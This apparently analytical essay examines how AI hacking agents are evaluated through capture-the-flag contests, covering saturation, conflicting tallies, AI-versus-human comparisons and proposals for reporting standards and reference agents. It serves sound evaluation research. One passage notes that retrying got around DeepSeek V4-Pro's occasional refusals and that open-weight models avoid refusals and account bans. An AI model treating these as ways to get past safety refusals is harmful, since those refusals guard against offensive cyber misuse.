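Critics of puzzle contests gained strong evidence in June 2026 from *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026), which tested Claude Code on a set of CTF challenges that the research institute RAND had earlier given to human participants. The participants, some with a security background, had up to eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025, but they almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total model cost of less than $20. The operators put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

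Both the models and the tools around them had changed between the studies, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another had left behind on a target, which saved time and money. Even allowing for this, the challenges had gone from nearly impossible for assisted novices to cheap and routine for an agent in less than a year. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that CTFs may be approaching saturation, where a test is too easy to distinguish between the systems being tested, and that evaluations should include active defenders.

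AISI has reached the same point with its own short tasks. Only six of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low limit partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate time horizons.

Adding teams to a saturated contest can barely raise the number of challenges that AI has solved, because a new team adds to that number only by solving a challenge that every earlier agent failed. AI vs. Humans had one such challenge left, so more teams could have raised the total by at most one.

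However, these results show only that particular sets of challenges are exhausted, and harder ones may still be possible. The AI entrant's 18th place at Codegate suggests that a difficult contest could still show the limits of at least that agent in July 2026. There are also many CTFs, and their organisers replace the challenges for every event. By contrast, AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Contests may therefore be better placed than evaluators to keep producing new tasks, even if each set remains useful for only a few months.

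Organisers could also give teams real targets, where there is no fixed number of flaws to find. Tenzai, a company that builds AI hacking agents, used open-weight models to win a three-month contest of this kind on the bug bounty platform HackerOne. A contest of this length rewards agents that can keep working on unfamiliar systems, and each flaw they find is both new information for the owner and evidence of what the model can do. Such a contest would still reveal little about stealth if the owners had agreed to the testing.

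Using open-weight models avoids some of the refusals and account bans that a team would face with a model like Astra. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but retrying a few times got around this. However, open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, so a contest that uses them would show roughly what the best closed models could do about half a year earlier.

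## Whether results can be repeated and compared

To measure how AI's hacking ability changes over time, we have to compare results that different people got on different tasks. The table separates three kinds of check that people easily confuse.

| Check | Question | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a run | Would the same agent get the same score again? | The same model, harness, budget and challenges, and several runs to show how much the score varies |
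| Repeating an event | Would a similar contest give a similar result with other entrants? | New challenges of the same difficulty, the same rules and a similar mix of teams |
| Comparing two events | Did AI improve, or was the second contest easier? | Something that stayed the same in both, such as one agent |

Repeating a run requires a working copy of everything the agent used, but developers withdraw old models and organisers shut down the servers that their challenges ran on. Nobody can repeat an event exactly, because players publish their solutions once it ends. To find out how much a result depended on who took part, an organiser could write twice as many challenges, divide them at random and hold two contests under the same rules.

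Comparing two events is harder still because many things change between them. The language-model contest at CSAW that Xi and colleagues describe has used a different scoring formula every year. In 2025 the organisers moved weight from solved challenges to creativity. A team that earned 80% for challenges, 40% for creativity and 70% for presentation would have scored 66 under the 2024 formula and 58 under the 2025 one.

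### One contest, several counts

Even the basic facts of a single contest can be hard to establish. Four accounts of AI vs. Humans give different numbers.

| Account | Teams | AI entrants | AI entrants with 19 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | 403 registered, 158 active | 7 agents from 6 teams | 4 |
| Hack The Box | 403 human teams, about 150 active | 8 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 161 | 8 | – |
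| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 163 | – | – |

Most of these differences probably come from how each party counted. Hack The Box's 403 "human teams" seems to be the total for the whole event. Anthropic's 161 is close to the number of active teams, since Petrov and Volkov's 152 active human teams and the eight AI teams add up to 160. The two lists of AI entrants seem to differ only by the agent missing from Petrov and Volkov's paper.

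A team's percentile depends on how many teams are counted. Claude's 30th place was in the top 8% of the 403 registered teams but only the top 19% of the 161 teams Anthropic counted.

Claude's rank also depended on its starting 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimated that Claude would otherwise have finished 22nd, ahead of every other AI team. This conflicts with CAI's 20th place, perhaps because Anthropic used a different version of the scoreboard. Either way, Claude would have solved 19 challenges. When many teams have the same score, half an hour can change an agent's rank considerably without changing what we know about its ability.

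A final score can also combine results from several set-ups. In PicoCTF, Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher copied challenges into an ordinary chat window. It did much better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. Its 32 solved challenges therefore came from a mixture of methods, and nobody could repeat the run from the score alone. In AI vs. Humans, Anthropic ran several copies of Claude at once on different challenges, so Claude's speed depended partly on how many copies the staff chose to run.

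### NeuroGrid's two groups

Hack The Box made a much larger comparison at Neurogrid in November 2025. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 120 AI-agent teams and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Both groups had 72 hours to work on 36 challenges in nine categories and at four levels of difficulty.

| Measure | AI-agent teams | Human-only teams |
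|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 73% | 46% |
| Average solve rate of teams with at least one solve | 27% | 16% |
| Solve rate on "Very Easy" challenges | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Solve rate on "Easy" challenges | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box's main finding is that AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. It divided the AI solve rate by the human solve rate for each of 36 challenges, then averaged the ratios. Suppose half of the AI teams and a quarter of the human teams solve one challenge, while 5% and 1% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 5, which average 3.5. But the AI teams' average solve rate across the two challenges is 27.5%, only about twice the human average of 13%.

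Hack The Box chose this method to stop the most popular challenges from dominating the result. However, it gives heavy weight to challenges that few people solved. If 10 of the 958 human teams solve a challenge, one more success among the AI teams could raise the ratio for that challenge from 4.0 to 4.8. We can estimate a simpler ratio from the table by multiplying each group's share of successful teams by those teams' average solve rate. This gives about 20% for the AI teams and 7% for the human teams, a ratio of roughly 2.7.

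Among the top 5% of teams, Hack The Box's ratio falls to 1.69. If Hack The Box ranked each group separately, this ratio compares about six AI teams with 48 human teams, so one unusually good or bad AI team could change it noticeably. The best human team still beat the best AI team, partly because the human group was eight times as large and had more chances to produce an exceptional score.

The AI advantage also varied with the difficulty and category of the challenge. The ratio was 2.4 on the easiest challenges, 3.89 at medium difficulty and 2.97 on the hardest. Secure coding had the highest ratio, 5.15, and forensics had the lowest, 1.68. Three challenges went unsolved by every AI team.

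The published figures for speed conflict. According to the Hack The Box report, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved challenges, and about four times as fast among the top 5%. An earlier news article, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, reported that the AI teams were "marginally slower on average". Hack The Box used median solving times, while the article may have used a mean distorted by a few very slow solves. Hack The Box also warns security managers not to dismiss AI's speed "based on aggregate totals alone", which suggests that another measure was less favourable to AI.

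### Flags and challenges

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI captured 41 of 45 flags at Neurogrid, and 0ca reports 38 of 45. These figures are not directly comparable with Hack The Box's 32 of 36 for the best AI team, which is a count of completed challenges. A challenge can have several flags, each marking one stage of the work, so an agent that captures four of five flags in a challenge gets credit for those four without completing it.

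CAI won the AI contest, so it was presumably Hack The Box's best AI team. The counts also match, since CAI missed four flags and the best AI team left four challenges incomplete. If they are the same team, its success rate was 91% by flags and 89% by challenges.

0ca's agent captured four of the five flags in a forensics challenge called Secret Meeting. The write-up lists 29 other challenges as solved and five as failed completely, which leaves one of the 36 unaccounted for. The agent therefore completed 29 or 30 challenges (81% or 83%) and captured 84% of the flags. The difference between the two measures is small here but could be large in a contest where a few long challenges contain most of the flags.

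### Who was in which group?

Teams in Neurogrid chose whether to enter the AI contest or the human one, so it wasn't a controlled experiment, although Hack The Box calls it the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. People who had already built a good hacking agent had a reason to enter the AI contest, while the human contest attracted beginners as well as experts. The AI group's higher solve rate could therefore come from better tools, more experienced people or both.

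Team sizes also varied. In *Neurogrid CTF: Human-Only 2025*, a player who competed alone as "Legendary Queue" describes finishing in the top four of 1,337. That is the number of human-only teams that registered, so a "team" in Hack The Box's figures can be one person.

The groups' labels are also unclear. Hack The Box says people oversaw the AI teams throughout and credits the results to people and AI working together. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues present the same contest as evidence of what autonomous agents can do. 0ca's entry combined unattended runs with solves that had a person in the loop. The 120 teams probably ranged from agents that ran alone to skilled people who directed a model step by step, so an average across them doesn't measure how well either approach works.

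An organiser could run an experiment by randomly assigning each team half of the challenges to attempt with AI and the rest to attempt without it. Differences in skill between teams would then largely cancel out. Competitors might dislike the restriction on AI use, and the organiser would have to enforce it.

### Human teams that use AI

Stopping contestants from using AI has become very difficult. In May 2026, Hack The Box held its Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a five-day contest for company teams. The rules allowed every team to use AI as a co-pilot, for example to summarise code or write scripts, but not to solve challenges autonomously. The contest therefore had no AI-free group for comparison.

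Some teams registered separate accounts for their agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 93 such accounts in 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of those ranked 26th to 100th. Only 46 of the accounts were active, and the accounts submitted 4.2% of all flags. These figures probably underestimate AI use, because a player who gets an answer from a chatbot can submit the flag from a personal account.

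The figures don't show that agents made teams better, as Hack The Box itself says in ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*. Strong teams may adopt new tools earlier. The article also gives the 3.2 and 1.69 ratios alongside the 2026 figures without mentioning that the ratios come from a different event, Neurogrid, so readers could easily mix up the two sets of results.

Hack The Box also compares the 2026 event with the two before it. Two teams solved every challenge in 2024, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026. The median solve came 26.1 hours after the start in 2024 and 13.8 hours after it in 2026. Hack The Box describes the mix of difficulty as comparable in one place, but warns elsewhere that the number and mix of challenges changed. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* points out that the entrants, their preparation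 and their tools changed too, and that the data can't separate the effects of these changes.

We can't compare the hours in the three-year comparison with the human times behind Petrov and Volkov's one-hour estimate. Petrov and Volkov's times are measured from when a participant first opened a challenge. The three-year comparison counts from the start of the event, so its hours also include sleep and time spent on other challenges.

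Organisers who want contests without AI have to rely largely on trust. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* asks players not to use language models but says of enforcement, "We won't." Its organisers point out that players who use their own computers could always run a model locally. sylvie reports that KalmarCTF let teams that declared little use of language models appear on a separate scoreboard without prizes. The lack of prizes gave teams little reason to lie, but the group included only teams that chose to join it.

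Hack The Box lets organisers choose whether AI agents can connect to its contest platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to other software. The default setting forbids AI, but Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* acknowledges that some players already use it. Blocking the connection doesn't stop players from pasting a challenge into a chatbot. According to sylvie, many players believed nobody could place well in one 2026 qualifying round without some use of AI.

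Human rankings are therefore no longer a stable scale. An agent that performed as well in 2026 as in 2025 could fall in the rankings because its human opponents had started to use similar agents. This already affects some published comparisons. Tang and colleagues rank their best agent second among the teams in their university contest, but 41 of the 95 participants had access to an AI assistant through the study.

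Researchers could still pay people to attempt challenges on supervised computers without AI, or reuse solving times from older contests. Paid testing would cost much more than using contest data, which is attractive because it is free, and the older times apply only to older challenges.

### In-house results seen from outside

Developers can repeat their own runs more easily than contest teams can. They keep old models and can test two versions side by side, as OpenAI did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders usually can't repeat those tests because many of the tasks are private and developers publish few transcripts. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a transcript of a successful attack may contain a working exploit for an unfixed flaw.

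In-house methods also change between models. OpenAI's CTF results for GPT-5 assumed 12 attempts at each challenge, while one set of its results for Astra allowed four. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt would solve it at least once 72% of the time with 12 attempts, but only 34% of the time with four. OpenAI also can't use its retired CTF collection to track progress from one model to the next, and AISI's move to offline testing caused a similar break in its results.

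Measuring a trend conflicts with finding the most that a model can do. A tester who always uses the same harness will eventually underestimate new models, but one who improves the harness for every release can't tell how much of a higher score came from the model. AISI partly avoids this problem by keeping a low token limit when it measures time horizons and using much higher token limits elsewhere. Developers could test each new model in both the previous harness and the best one available, and report both scores.

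### A reporting minimum

Contest teams and in-house testers could make their results much easier to check by reporting the same basic information.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and level of access |
| Harness | Code or a full description, including tool versions |
| Human interventions | When each one happened and what the person did |
| Budget | Tokens, money, running time and number of copies running at once |
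| Attempts | How many the agent made at each challenge, including failures |
| Logs | A complete record of the agent's actions and their results |
| Challenges | An archived copy that still works |
| Reference agent | Its score on the same challenges |

Readers need to know the model version because a company may sell several models under one name. Anthropic calls its entrant in seven contests "Claude", though it released new models during those months. The harness matters just as much. Tang and colleagues raised one model's score from 3 challenges to 12 by changing the harness. 0ca used four models and four harnesses in a single entry, so the score of 38 flags can't be credited to any one of them, but the write-up shows which combination solved each challenge.

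CSAW labels its entries human-in-the-loop, autonomous or hybrid, but "hybrid" could cover anything from one word of encouragement to a person writing half of the exploit. A list of interventions would show how much people helped. According to its agenda, a September 2026 contest at Imperial College London penalises any human intervention during the agents' five-and-a-half-hour run. That makes the agents easier to compare, but it also gives teams a reason to hide human help and rules out a method that real attackers would use. A contest meant to find latent capability should allow interventions and require teams to record them.

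Knowing the budget lets readers tell whether an agent reached the limit of its ability or ran out of money. OtterSec argues that scores in puzzle contests increasingly measure token budgets rather than skill. If so, two teams with identical agents could get very different scores because one could afford to run its agent longer. Running times should include when the agent started and stopped, so that readers can allow for a late launch like Claude's or an early stop like CAI's. The number of attempts is just as important, because a team that restarts its agent 30 times and reports only the success makes the agent look much more reliable than it is.

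Other people can use logs to find out whether an agent failed because of the model, the harness or a refusal, which they can't tell from the score alone. If a log contains a dangerous exploit, the team could give it to the organiser privately. A harness can record commands, token use and attempts automatically, which spares hobbyists the burden of writing everything down.

Archiving challenges lets others repeat a run or try a new agent on them. This requires working copies of any servers involved and permission to share them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *NYU CTF Bench* contains results for 400 items from 15 submissions, along with records of what the agents did. But the lab has not released its copies of the data because some of the material has no clear sharing terms. An organiser could avoid this by asking challenge authors and entrants for permission before the contest. To keep future models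 from training on the answers, it could also keep some challenges unpublished and give them to an institution that runs agents on request.

### An agent that enters every contest

The first seven items help people understand and repeat one result, but they can't show whether one contest was easier than another. To compare difficulty, organisers could enter a reference agent with the same model, harness and budget in every event.

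Suppose a spring contest and an autumn contest each have 40 challenges. The winner solves 24 in spring and 31 in autumn. The table shows two possible scores for the reference agent in autumn.

| Contest | Reference agent | Winner | Winner's odds divided by the reference agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 2.3 |
| Autumn, if the challenges were easier | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 2.3 |
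| Autumn, if the winner was better | 16 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 5.2 |

If the unchanged reference agent also goes from solving 16 challenges to solving 24, the autumn challenges were probably easier. If it solves 16 again, the challenges were about as hard as before and the new winner is better than the old one.

The last column makes the comparison more exact. The odds are the number of solved challenges divided by the number of unsolved ones, so the spring winner's odds are 24/16, or 1.5. Under the exam formula that Peters used for time horizons, an agent's odds of solving a challenge are

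p / (1 − p) = e^(a(θ − β))

Here θ is again the agent's ability and β the difficulty of the challenge. Dividing the winner's odds by the reference agent's cancels out the difficulty and gives e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂)), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' abilities. The cancellation is exact only when all the challenges in an event are equally hard, but the ratio is a better guide than the difference in raw scores.

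Luck also affects the reference agent's score. If the agent has a 40% chance of solving each of 40 challenges, its score will typically vary by about three challenges from run to run. Averaging five runs reduces this variation to about 1.4 challenges. This need not be expensive. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 cost about $57 per run in the university contest, so five runs would cost about $285.

A poorly chosen reference agent could still give misleading results. Palisade's React&Plan entered both Hack The Box contests in March 2025, but it scored lower in the second partly because it couldn't reach external machines, so we can't use the drop to judge how much harder that contest was. A reference agent must be able to attempt every kind of challenge. Using two or three with different strengths would also show whether a contest had become easier in general or only for one type of agent.

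Organisers should build the reference agent on an open-weight model and keep their own copy, because a developer can withdraw or alter a model that runs on its own servers. They would have to replace the agent once it solved nearly every challenge. If the old and new agents both entered a few of the same contests, organisers could link the earlier results to the later ones.

Developers could run the same agent on their private tasks and publish its score. Outsiders still would not see the tasks, but they could judge roughly how hard the tasks were and compare the developer's result with those from open contests.
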